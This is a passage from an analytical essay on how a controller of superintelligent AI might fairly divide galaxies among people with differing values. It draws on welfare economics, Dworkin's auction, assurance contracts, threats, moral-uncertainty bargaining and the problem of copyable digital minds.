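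Better AI would probably still remove much of this obstacle. A system that could predict what Ben would choose if really offered a far galaxy for two near ones wouldn't need to ask him. It could check its prediction with small real choices, though people who knew how the controller would use the results might start choosing strategically. Distance is harder to overcome. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Mars rovers have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Signals to another large galaxy take millions of years, so a controller would have to send out AI systems that already knew what Ben wanted and could adapt his wishes to whatever they found.

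### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities. If people's probabilities differ, they can also gain by betting, and a controller who uses fixed weights will miss those gains.

In Critch's example, a robot is about to find a cake and can give it to Alice, give it to Bob or split it equally between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10 percent sure that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet to an equal split, which gives each of them 20.

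No fixed pair of weights produces the bet. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot gives that person the whole cake whatever the colour. If the weights are closer than that, it always halves the cake. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but it still can't match the bet for both people. Critch proved that an efficient policy for people with different beliefs must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to whatever the machine then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1. Alice then gets the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20. If two people share the same beliefs, their weights never shift, and the result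 is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on a simulated frozen lake. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip. On a lake where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. It turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, because the second principal would have given that run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped. The first principal, who had ruled out slips, immediately lost all weight, and the agent went to goal 2.

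Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected to get at each step, which fell sharply once the agent changed course or the first slip happened. They warn that a loser may be tempted to stop cooperating. A controller could prevent that, since the loser would have no way out. But a policy that keeps settling bets can remove a value system. If one party gives each observation 1.01 times the probability the other gives it, its relative weight grows about 21,000-fold over a thousand observations. Being good at predicting sensor readings doesn't make somebody's values better. Critch notes that the calculation looks just like that of an agent learning which person's values are correct, even if there is no such fact to learn.

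It is also unclear how much a controller loses by refusing such bets. Whatever colour the cake looks, the bet produces a total of 30, while halving the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong. A controller with better information than either might reasonably think it was protecting them from a mistake. But a controller that overrides people's beliefs is no longer giving them what they would have agreed to.

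Critch's result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before she bets. Lasting disagreements may become rare once everyone has superintelligent advice, and fixed weights would then usually be enough. If some disagreements remain, a controller that knew what each person believed could use shifting weights as easily as fixed ones. People would then have a reason to misreport their beliefs as well as their values.

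### Values that people haven't worked out yet

People work out part of what they value by arguing with others, so the values of 10, 1, 1 and 2 that we have assigned to Ana and Ben could change. If Ben persuaded Ana that a far galaxy should be worth 3 to her, a controller with equal weights would have to give her all the far ones too. A controller who divided the galaxies before that argument would be serving values that Ana was about to give up. The controller's own values may also depend on whom it argues with.

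In the same piece where it estimated the best number of powerholders, Forethought worries that the people around a dictator would depend on the dictator completely, and that few of them would argue hard for different values. The same could happen in a small group whose members already think alike, such as officials from one presidential administration. Forethought suspects that two groups with different ideologies would reflect better than one, so a joint coup by an AI company and a government might do less damage in this respect than a coup by either alone. But this works only if the powerholders spend time with one another rather than each retreating into a circle of friends and flattering AI systems.

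Forethought also expects some benefit from champions of rare values. Suppose nearly everyone thinks only conscious experience matters, but would care about some quite different good if they knew of it. A powerholder who already cared about that good could use AI labour to develop the strongest case for it and then try to persuade the others. People without power could try too, but they might not have AI good enough to develop their ideas, and powerholders might not take them seriously. They might also be afraid to push too hard against people whose goodwill they depend on.

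Powerholders may not need champions if at least one powerholder is what Forethought calls a "superreflector". A superreflector tells superintelligent AI systems to build the best case for every known human value system, and to invent millions of new ones, in search of ideas that powerholders would accept on reflection. Forethought expects a superreflector to find everything the champions would have found, and more. It guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would be superreflectors, so adding powerholders could keep helping until there are about 10,000 of them. If the rate is one in ten, a lone controller has a 10 percent chance of being a superreflector, and a group of ten randomly chosen powerholders has about a 65 percent chance of including one. If the rate is one in 10,000, a lone controller's chance is 0.01 percent, and it takes a group of 10,000 to have a similar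 chance of including one.

Those rates are guesses, and Forethought is even less sure how common champions are. The rates also describe people who reflect without much prompting. Somebody who had decided to act for everyone's benefit might be more willing than average to order such a search, and it would use a trivial share of the resources of a person who controlled most of the world's AI.

But better AI helps here only if the controller wants to hear objections. The same systems could produce the best arguments against the controller's views or endless reasons to keep them, depending on what the controller asked for. A controller could give its critics as much AI labour as they wanted, which would solve one of the problems that Forethought sees for people without power. The critics would still have reason to hold back their objections as long as the controller could take that labour away.

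## Could a controller hand out resources and let the recipients trade?

A controller could also leave the calculation to the people whose values are at stake. It would first define what people can own, such as a galaxy or the right to settle a star system in a thousand years. It would then give everyone the same *endowment* (a share they can trade freely) and enforce their contracts.

Ana and Ben would each start with 50 near galaxies and 50 far ones, a share worth 550 to Ana and 150 to Ben. If they trade one for one, Ana swaps all her far galaxies for all of Ben's near ones. Her galaxies are then worth 1,000 to her, and his are worth 200 to him. A well-informed controller could have given them the same galaxies directly, but with trade neither has to tell anyone what a galaxy is worth to them.

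They might not settle on that price, though. Ben could refuse to sell a near galaxy for less than two far ones. Ana could then buy only 25 near galaxies with her 50 far ones, giving her 75 near galaxies, worth 750 to her. Ben would have 100 far galaxies and 25 near ones, worth 225 to him. So he can gain by holding out for a better price, much as he could gain by lying to the controller. This matters less in a large market, where Ana could buy from somebody else and no single person could move the price much.

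### Efficiency without envy

*The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond 1997) sets out two theorems about markets in which everyone takes prices as given. The first is that if people can buy and sell everything they care about, the result is Pareto efficient. Suppose some other division would make one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must have been unable to afford their new share, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something else they wanted. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both consist of the same galaxies at the same prices.

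The proof assumes that people always want a bit more of something, which may not be true of people with satiable values. If Ana had all she could ever use, she might keep 20 far galaxies that would make Ben better off, even though giving them up would not make her worse off. Without the assumption, the theorem guarantees only that no other division would make everyone better off.

The second theorem is roughly the reverse of the first. A controller that wants a particular efficient division can get it from a market by redistributing wealth beforehand. This requires stronger assumptions, including that preferences are *convex*, meaning that people like a mixture of two shares at least as much as the worse of the two. The controller also once again needs to know what people value, so that it can choose the right wealth for each person. Hammond warns that the same market may have other equilibria,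 some much less desirable.

An efficient division can still leave one person with nearly everything, so starting wealth matters a great deal. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, each person could have bought anyone else's share and chose not to. The division is therefore *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, and by the first theorem it is also efficient. Economists call this arrangement competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and Varian (1974) studied it in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*.

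The arrangement also needs very little communication. According to Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, no other method that guarantees efficiency without envy needs people to send less information, in a precise sense. But if preferences aren't convex, there may be no efficient division without envy. Suppose two people each need 80 of the same 100 galaxies for a project and have no use for fewer. An even split is useless to both, and if one of them gets 80, the other envies them.

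Equal budgets don't produce equal gains either. Suppose nine people share Ana's values and one shares Ben's, and each starts with 50 galaxies of each kind. So many people want near galaxies that one trades for nine far ones. Each of the nine can trade their 50 far galaxies for only about 5.6 near ones, which raises the value of their share from 550 to about 556. The tenth person trades 50 near galaxies for 450 far ones, which raises the value of their share from 150 to 1,000. People who want what few others want gain the most in such a market, which benefits minorities with unusual values.

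### Dworkin's auction

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar mechanism to explain what it means to give people equal shares of resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes his example, in which survivors of a shipwreck reach an uninhabited island and want to divide its resources fairly. An auctioneer gives each survivor the same number of tokens, sorts the resources into lots and proposes a price for each lot. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

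Suppose there are 100 near galaxies and 100 far ones. Ana and Ben each get 100 tokens, and the auctioneer starts by charging two tokens for a near galaxy and half a token for a far one. At those prices, Ana asks for 50 near galaxies and Ben asks for 200 far ones. That is too few near galaxies and too many far ones, so the auctioneer lowers the price of near galaxies and raises the price of far ones until both cost one token. Ana then buys all the near galaxies and Ben buys all the far ones.

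The survivors want a division in which nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin called this the *envy test* and thought it too weak by itself. A controller could turn every galaxy into something only Ben liked and split them equally between Ben and Ana, and Ana still wouldn't envy him. The auction improves on this because what people pay depends on what others would have done with the same resources. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of teaching notes, explains that a tiny apartment in Manhattan could count as an equal share with a large ranch in Wyoming, because many more people want to live in Manhattan.

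Much depends on how the auctioneer groups galaxies into lots. If galaxies were sold only in pairs, one near and one far, Ana and Ben would each buy 50 pairs and do no better than with an even split. A controller that didn't know people's values could easily make this mistake, so it should let buyers split lots and resell the parts.

### Values that concern other people's shares

Both the auction and the envy test work best when people care only about their own shares, but moral trade exists because people also care what others do with theirs. If Ben filled his galaxies with factory farms, Ana might think it a catastrophe and still not envy him. If galaxies were all that people could trade, she would have to buy his to stop him.

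If the controller also enforced contracts about how people use what they own, one person could pay another to keep factory farms out of his galaxies. Hammond shows that markets can, in principle, cover effects of this kind. People trade the right to affect one another, and each pays a personal price for any shared good. These *Lindahl prices* reflect how much a little more of the good is worth to each person. In Forethought's model with 10 billion people, each person would pay a ten-billionth of a dollar for each dollar of consensium, the shared good. At that price, everyone would want $99 trillion of it, the same amount they would choose if they coordinated.

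But somebody has to set the personal prices, and anyone who claimed not to care about consensium would get a price of zero while still benefiting from whatever the others bought. This *free-riding* explains why people with equal endowments buy no consensium at all in that model if they spend separately. Everyone would rather contribute their part than have no consensium, but they would like it even more if others contributed while they bought self-sims. Charging for access, as a private park does, wouldn't prevent this, because people can be glad that consensium exists without having access to it.

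An *assurance contract* is a promise to contribute only if enough other people promise too. Forethought first considers a contract that takes effect only if everyone who cares about consensium signs. Signing is then safe, but one stubborn person, or one mistake about who cares, stops the deal. A contract that needs only 90 percent of people to sign can still take effect if some refuse, but it gives each person a reason to refuse, since the others may reach 90 percent without them.

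Forethought models this as a choice that N people make at the same time. Each values a dollar of consensium at *m* dollars of self-sims. If at least a fraction *q* of them sign, each signer pays $1, and qN dollars go to consensium. (The model treats any extra payments as lost.) A person who signs a successful contract gains mqN − 1, and one who doesn't sign gains mqN. Signing therefore pays only when one signature makes the difference. If X is the number of other people who sign, people are indifferent between signing and refusing when

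Pr(X = qN − 1) × (mqN − 1) = Pr(X ≥ qN)

The left side is the expected gain from adding the deciding signature, and the right side is the expected cost of paying a dollar when enough others have already signed. With 1,000 people, *m* at 1 percent and *q* at 90 percent, each signer gets $9 worth of consensium for $1 if the contract succeeds. The equation holds when each person signs with about 89.5 percent probability, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium.

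Larger populations help if *m* stays the same, because the gains grow with N. With 100 million people and *m* at 0.1 percent, the contract succeeds about 99 percent of the time. If *m* is only 0.001 percent, success would still give each person $900 worth of consensium for a dollar, but it almost never happens. (Forethought puts the chance at 0.001 percent, though solving its equation gives about 0.1 percent.)

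Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. A *dominant assurance contract* also pays signers a small sum if the deal fails, but this doesn't stop people from free-riding in the hope that the deal will succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* attracts donors by matching their gifts, so it needs an outside sponsor. A controller could be the sponsor if it held back some resources before handing out the rest, but this would amount to a tax that nobody had voted for. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that, for some kinds of one-shot scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had contributed in earlier rounds.

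Superintelligent AI might make people's choices predictable enough for the unanimous contract to work. But Forethought thinks people could then free-ride by changing themselves. If Ana expects an offer, she can edit her own values to stop caring about consensium. The contract's designer will predict her refusal and leave her out, and the others will pay for what she used to want, but if everyone does this, nobody pays. The designer could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared, but people might already have changed themselves by then, so each side would race to commit first.

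For these reasons Forethought prefers taxation, and would keep at least one government with the power to tax after superintelligence arrives. That requires a central authority, which a market had seemed to make unnecessary. A single controller could already collect taxes, so it could let the recipients vote on them and enforce the result. In Forethought's model, all 10 billion people would vote to pay $9,900 of their $10,000 in tax. Their endowments would then matter much more for the vote that comes with them than for trade.

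People in a real population would disagree about which goods to fund. Forethought concedes that even in a democracy, minorities may pay for goods they don't care about while nobody funds the ones they do. Smaller groups could tax their own members to fund these goods, but members who were free to leave could do so to avoid the tax.

### Threats

A controller that enforces every contract may also make threats more credible. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. People who trade, by contrast, can agree that the power to make binding deals did no harm.

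Extortion and trade are often hard to tell apart. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoffs as bargaining over the gains from trade, because both sides do better if the victim pays than if the threat is carried out. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* describes ordinary negotiation as a series of threats from both sides. On this view, the important thing is to settle the default, meaning what happens if nobody offers or threatens anything.

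The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* describes a neighbour whose planned house extension would block your view of the sea. If your neighbour wants the extension but values it less than you value the view, you both gain when you pay to stop it. But the neighbour may have drawn up the plan only to get money out of you, and you can't easily find out. Victoria would have the same problem if Paul started eating more meat so that she would pay him to stop.

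Even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel the gains from trade. Some moral views give bad things much more weight than good ones, and terrible things might also take fewer resources to create. Suppose a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. If people use 1 percent of all galaxies to carry out threats, and the other 99 percent flourish, the total is slightly worse than nothing. Threats also do damage when they always succeed and so are never carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

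Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that parties with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. A controller wouldn't need their agreement. It could forbid extortion, watch for it, and refuse to enforce any contract that committed someone to do harm if another person didn't pay. Here a controller could do better than a world of equals, especially by the standards of people who care most about avoiding terrible outcomes. Nobody knows how much better, because that depends on how often equals would threaten one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied this closely, and they say little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

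The controller would still need a rule that separated threats from offers. Banning all payments for not doing something would stop Alice, but it would also stop Paul from giving up meat in return for Victoria's donations. A ban that applied only to people who meant to extort would allow Paul's deal, but the controller would have to know what he and Alice would have done if nobody could pay them. AI that could predict people's choices might be able to work this out well enough.

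Outlawing a short list of acts, such as torturing animals or digital minds, whatever the motive, would be simpler. Hardly anyone wants these things for their own sake, so people would lose little from the ban. But people would then try to add whatever else they disliked to the list, because a ban would save them from paying others to stop. A long list could damage minority values as much as the majority bans that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about. The controller could also make threats itself, and nobody could forbid those.

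### After the first trades

Equal endowments wouldn't stay equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's remark that people's differences in skill, care and industry would immediately upset any equal division. In Robert Nozick's example, a million people each gladly pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick thought that the new distribution must be just if the old one was, since people were free to spend what they owned.

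Forethought expects people whose wants have diminishing returns to sell most of what they own to people with linear values. If they do, sales of galaxies could concentrate ownership much further. Each seller may be content, but the sales can harm everyone who cares about shared goods. In Forethought's model, matching each other's spending on consensium is worthwhile only if at least 5 billion people take part. If 6 billion of the 10 billion owners sold almost everything to the rest, the remaining 4 billion would go back to buying self-sims.

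Some recipients would also make bad deals. Suppose Ben has a better AI adviser, which persuades Ana that near galaxies will soon be uninhabitable. She sells him her 50 near galaxies for 10 far ones. The value of her share, by her real values, falls from 550 to 60, while Ben's rises only from 150 to 180. The welfare theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that people's choices show what is good for them. Hammond calls this an ethical value judgement, and notes that most governments reject it in some cases, as when they restrict narcotics or make children go to school.

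The controller could reduce the problem by including an equally good adviser in everyone's endowment. It should probably also make sure that people have enough to live on before it opens the market, since a galaxy is no use to someone who needs food now. In Forethought's model, a person who has spent only a dollar on basics gains about as much from a second dollar of basics as from $17 of self-sims. People who already owned food and houses when the market opened could therefore buy distant galaxies very cheaply from people who didn't.

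Luck would also upset equality. Two people might pay the same for distant galaxies, and one might find that aliens had already settled theirs. Dworkin answered that if both could have insured against such a loss, the choice to insure or not was part of what each had bought, so someone who lost after choosing not to insure had no complaint. Nobody can buy insurance against being born blind. For such cases, he would tax everyone the premium an average person would have paid and use the money to compensate those affected, which again requires an authority that can tax.

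People born after the market opens have a stronger complaint. Suppose an impatient group trades its rights to ten star systems in a thousand years for one system today. The group's descendants will have lost ten systems, and they may not share their ancestors' impatience. Dworkin rejected "starting-gate" theories, which hold that fairness requires only equal resources at the beginning, regardless of what happens later. If justice requires an auction when the survivors land, it is hard to see why it wouldn't require another one later. But he also opposed repeated auctions, because people who had worked hard would lose what they had built.

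A controller could lease galaxies to people instead of selling them. That would leave something for later generations, but tenants would have less reason to begin projects that would outlast their leases. Just reaching a distant galaxy may take millions of years.

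## Who should receive a share, how large, and with what limits?

Ana and Ben started with equal endowments. The meaning of "equal" is fairly clear for two people but not for a larger population. Suppose a controller has 1,000,000 galaxies to divide among 1,000 people. Of these, 980 are content with one galaxy each and have no use for a second. Another 15 hold moral view A, and the remaining 5 hold moral view B. Both views are linear, and neither group sees any value in what the other would do with its galaxies.

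| Rule | The 980 | The 15 who hold A | The 5 who hold B | Galaxies left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 980,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 979,020 |
| Equal shares per value system | 333,333 | 333,333 | 333,333 | 332,353 |
| Satiable values first, the rest by head | 980 | 749,265 | 249,755 | 0 |

Equal shares per person sound fair, but they leave nearly all the galaxies with people who have no use for them. Trade could help, because few real people would be so content that they had no reason to sell. An owner might trade galaxies they didn't need for a better-placed one, or for a promise that nobody would do anything terrible in the others.

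Equal shares per value system favour views that few people hold. Each holder of B gets about 67,000 galaxies, each holder of A gets about 22,000, and each of the 980 gets 340.

Meeting the satiable values first gives A and B about 50 times what they would get from equal shares per person, and the 980 lose nothing they wanted. But it gives 49,951 galaxies to a person who asks for everything and only one to a person who asks for little. Somebody content with one galaxy who slightly prefers A to B could claim to hold A, which would move nearly 12,000 galaxies from B's side to A's. The 980 would also have nothing in reserve if their values changed. Giving each of them 100 galaxies instead of one seems a reasonable way to protect them, since it would take less than a tenth of A's and B's galaxies.

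### If the controller doesn't know which morality is right

These rules count people or the views they hold. A controller might instead want to give resources to whatever is truly good, but be unsure what that is. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and call the probability that someone assigns to a moral theory their *credence* in it.

The most popular answer is to score each option by each theory, multiply the scores by the credences, and choose the option with the highest total. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show what this does to Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that values a dollar for deworming five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in a theory that says the reverse. If she gives *d* percent to deworming, the total is

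0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when *d* is 100, so the theory with 60 percent credence gets all the money. A controller with the same credences in A and B, and the same way of comparing them, would give A every galaxy. The method also requires a common scale, which the theories may not have. And a theory on which the stakes are astronomical, such as saving souls from eternal damnation, can determine the decision even if Jane gives it almost no credence.

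The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a *moral parliament* instead. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* develops a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Some have proposed that a powerful AI simulate such a parliament. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of a utilitarian delegation that wants to replace humans with digital life, which the Kantians fiercely oppose. But the paper warns that a parliament doesn't guarantee a good result for humans.

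Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the votes with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let uᵢ(a) be the value of option *a* according to theory *i*, dᵢ the value of what happens if the theories don't agree, and pᵢ the credence in the theory. The theories settle on the option that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

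Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten doesn't change which option wins, so the theories don't need a common scale, and none can dominate by assigning higher stakes. If two linear theories would get nothing without an agreement, each gets a share equal to its credence.

To apply the formula to the 1,000 people, we weight each group by its proportion of the population. If nobody gets anything without an agreement, the result is the last row of the table. The 980 get one galaxy each, because a galaxy that meets an unmet want raises the product far more than one extra galaxy for A or B. The two linear views then split the rest three to one. A bargain can therefore produce the same division as meeting satiable values first, so that policy need not be a special favour to people with modest wants.

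However, the result can depend heavily on the default, and in a metaphorical bargain there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several defaults, including doing nothing, the worst outcome for each theory, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. The lottery default gives risk-averse theories smaller shares. Suppose a theory has 60 percent credence and values a share of the budget by its square root. Under that theory, a certain 36 percent is as good as a 60 percent chance of the whole budget. In a bargain with a risk-neutral theory, the first theory then gets only half the budget.

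Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, objects that a theory shouldn't lose money because of its attitude to risk. He proposes giving each theory a budget in proportion to one's credence in it, which the theory can spend or trade. If Jane had 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations, she would split her money 60 to 40 between them. Theories can also trade one kind of resource for another. If one theory favours using a person's working hours for climate research and the other favours using her money for global health, the second can sell its share of her hours to the first.

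Such trades are moral trade within one person. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane is torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is very good and a theory on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. A fertility charity scores 10 on the first and −10 on the second, and a contraception charity scores the reverse. Bed nets against malaria score 3 on both. If Jane gives half her money to each theory's favourite charity, the gifts cancel out, as with Ord's two colleagues and their gun campaigns. Buying bed nets instead is a trade that is better on both theories.

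With budgets as the default, the 980 have no reason to make a deal, since they already have all they want. Kaczmarek and colleagues allow either choice in a similar case, where a common-sense theory doesn't mind whether a man buys his dream car or gives the money away. Suppose the 980 give up their spare galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of Nash's formula without the exponents, so credence affects the size of a theory's budget but not its strength in bargaining. If we treat A and B as one bargainer each, they divide the 979,020 spare galaxies equally, and A ends up with 504,510 and B with 494,510. If the 20 people count as separate bargainers, the split is three to one again, and A gets almost 245,000 more galaxies.

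It also matters whether the theories bargain over everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on preventing human extinction. She is torn equally between a theory that gives much more weight to the money and favors preventing extinction, and one that gives much more weight to not killing. Each theory gets its way on the decision it gives more weight to if they bargain over both together. If they bargain over one decision at a time, neither has anything to offer, and a coin toss settles each decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider together all the decisions she can make together. A controller would therefore do better to settle the galaxies, the treatment of animals and the limits on each share in one agreement rather than separately.

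In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of adding up scores. By 2024 they thought it neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

Philanthropists already divide money in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, calls its approach *worldview diversification*. As Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it, the organisation splits its credence among several worldviews, each a combination of moral and factual positions, and allocates some resources to each. They find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise, but the organisation uses it to guide billions of dollars of spending. So a single owner will sometimes divide a large fortune among moral views without being forced to, though the owner still chooses which worldviews to fund.

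The main weakness of using moral uncertainty to decide who gets a share is that people get nothing if the controller has no credence in their views. If the controller has 60 percent credence in A and 40 percent in B, A gets 600,000 galaxies, B gets 400,000, and the other 980 people get nothing. But a theory that nobody holds can get a budget if the controller thinks it might be true, which trade between people would not provide. Dividing by credence protects against the controller's own mistakes, while dividing by person respects claims that people have whether or not they are right. A controller that cared about both could set aside some of the galaxies for each.

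### Splitting views and copying people

Equal shares per value system give groups a reason to split. If the holders of A divided into ten sects with slightly different doctrines, there would be 12 value systems instead of three, and the sects would together get about 833,000 galaxies. It would be hard to write a rule for how different two doctrines must be to count as separate value systems.

Weighting each view by credence or by number of holders prevents a view from gaining a larger share by being split into identical copies. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, a theory with a credence of 0.4 has the same influence as two identical copies with 0.2 each, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

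But if the weights depend on the number of holders, people have a reason to multiply, and digital people could do so very quickly. Suppose the five holders of B are digital and each makes 999 copies, so that B has 5,000 holders. If the controller meets satiable values first and divides the rest by head, B gets about 996,000 galaxies, and A's total falls from 749,265 to about 3,000. Copying is also a problem with satiable values, because if every new person can claim a galaxy, a group of contented people who keep copying themselves will need as much as any group with linear values.

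Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, find the same problem with votes. A society whose digital members can copy themselves has to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that people can buy power by paying for copies. They describe a system where anyone who makes a copy or has a child splits their vote with the new person, so each "clan" keeps the same total however fast it grows. They also mention the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to give more votes to minds that run on faster computers. That would stop people from running many slow, cheap copies to gain votes, but it would favour anyone rich enough to run fast.

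The clan rule would work for galaxies too, since the holders of B would keep 249,755 galaxies however many copies they made. The drawback is that a new person's share would depend on how many copies their parent chose to make, which the new person can't control. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a would-be parent could be required to first set aside enough for the new mind to live well without further help. If the controller combined this requirement with the clan rule, no group could grow at another's expense and no one would start life destitute.

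Such a rule covers future people only through their parents. Forethought notes that on many views in population ethics, creating sufficiently happy lives is good, but people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence. In the example, those people get galaxies only if A or B favours creating them. A controller with some credence in such a view could set aside a budget for it and appoint trustees to spend the budget.

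### Animals and AI systems

A share is useful only to someone who can decide what to do with it. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from groups who protested and argued for themselves, which chickens cannot do. AI systems may be a harder case, because people could design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy forms of servitude that might still be bad, and the wishes those minds expressed would mostly reflect what their makers wanted.

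Bostrom and colleagues use the term *mind crime* for computations that are wrong in themselves, for example because they create conscious minds and mistreat them. They give several reasons to expect that people would overlook it. Lawmakers have no experience of protecting digital minds, which may run deep inside a processor with no face or voice to show distress. It is also unclear what would count as mistreatment. Some AI systems as intelligent as humans might have no interest in avoiding treatment that would exploit a person, while others might have all the interests humans have.

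Giving all AI systems a galaxy to share would be a poor substitute for finding out what each kind needs. If every running copy of an AI system counted as a person, whoever owned the most computers could create the most recipients. It seems better to protect animals and digital minds with a rule that applies within everyone's share, and to give separate shares only to those who can understand and use them. Deciding who qualifies for a share would be hard, and the people deciding would have a stake in the outcome.

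### Limits inside a share

Suppose view B is that suffering is good, and its five holders want to fill their galaxies with tormented minds. The rules in the table would give them between 5,000 and 333,333 galaxies. In a market, everyone else would have to pay them to stop, as Ana would with Ben's factory farms. A controller who wanted to prevent cruelty would have to ban it before giving out the shares, so that nobody received a right to be cruel that they could sell.

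Bostrom and colleagues suggest one way to set limits. They favour meeting a wide range of values that people have little objection to apart from the cost. This test would allow a temple on a distant planet, because most people who don't want to pay for it have nothing else against it. It would rule out torture, which they object to whatever the price. The test is less helpful for aims that offend people without hurting anybody, such as a society with sexual customs that most people find disgusting.

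Enforcing even a narrow ban would require inspection, because fast computers could produce a large amount of suffering in a short time without anyone outside noticing. Recipients therefore couldn't have complete privacy, and whoever inspected them would have a great deal of power over them. The controller could limit this by using AI inspectors that report only banned acts.

States raise the problem in a different form. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people live under a dictator, and the controller gives each government 1,000 galaxies per citizen. The dictator would then control 300,000 galaxies and everyone ever born there. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from elites or the public, so the citizens might never be able to remove the dictator or his heirs. There would be many different governments across the galaxies,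 but each inhabitant would still live under a single controller. The same could happen on a smaller scale in a religious community or a family.

Giving the shares to individuals, who could pool them if they wished, would help. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. They see this as a reason to guarantee everyone some power that nobody can take away. In the dictator's galaxies, that might mean a right to leave with one's share.

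Even a right to leave might offer little protection if AI could talk people into staying. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could get almost any unaided human to accept almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the agreement. A child born in the dictator's galaxies would need such an adviser from an early age, and someone other than the dictator would have to supply it.

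### What a minimal guarantee would achieve

Bostrom and colleagues also propose criteria for judging policies on superintelligent AI, and these would guarantee much less than any rule in the table. One is *universal benefit*, which means that everyone who is alive when superintelligence arrives, or who could be harmed by its arrival, gets some of the gains. They argue that this is fair because everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if the project goes wrong, so she should gain if it goes well. They don't say how much she should get.

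Another criterion is *epsilon-magnanimity*, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It requires that a wide range of satiable values be met once a tiny fraction of all resources is enough to meet them. By the paper's figures, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. As the world gets richer, it matters less whether the rich are very or only slightly generous, and more that they aren't completely indifferent. A planner who cares only a little about animals will allow factory farming in a poor world but discourage it in a rich enough one, whereas a planner who doesn't care at all will never discourage it.

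This reasoning depends on satiable values. If a controller who held view A gave up 0.1 percent of the galaxies, or 1,000, it could satisfy all 980 people with satiable values and have 20 galaxies left over. Another 0.1 percent given to the holders of B would be only 0.4 percent of what they would get if the controller met satiable values first and divided the rest by head. A guarantee of getting something is therefore worth very little to people with linear values.

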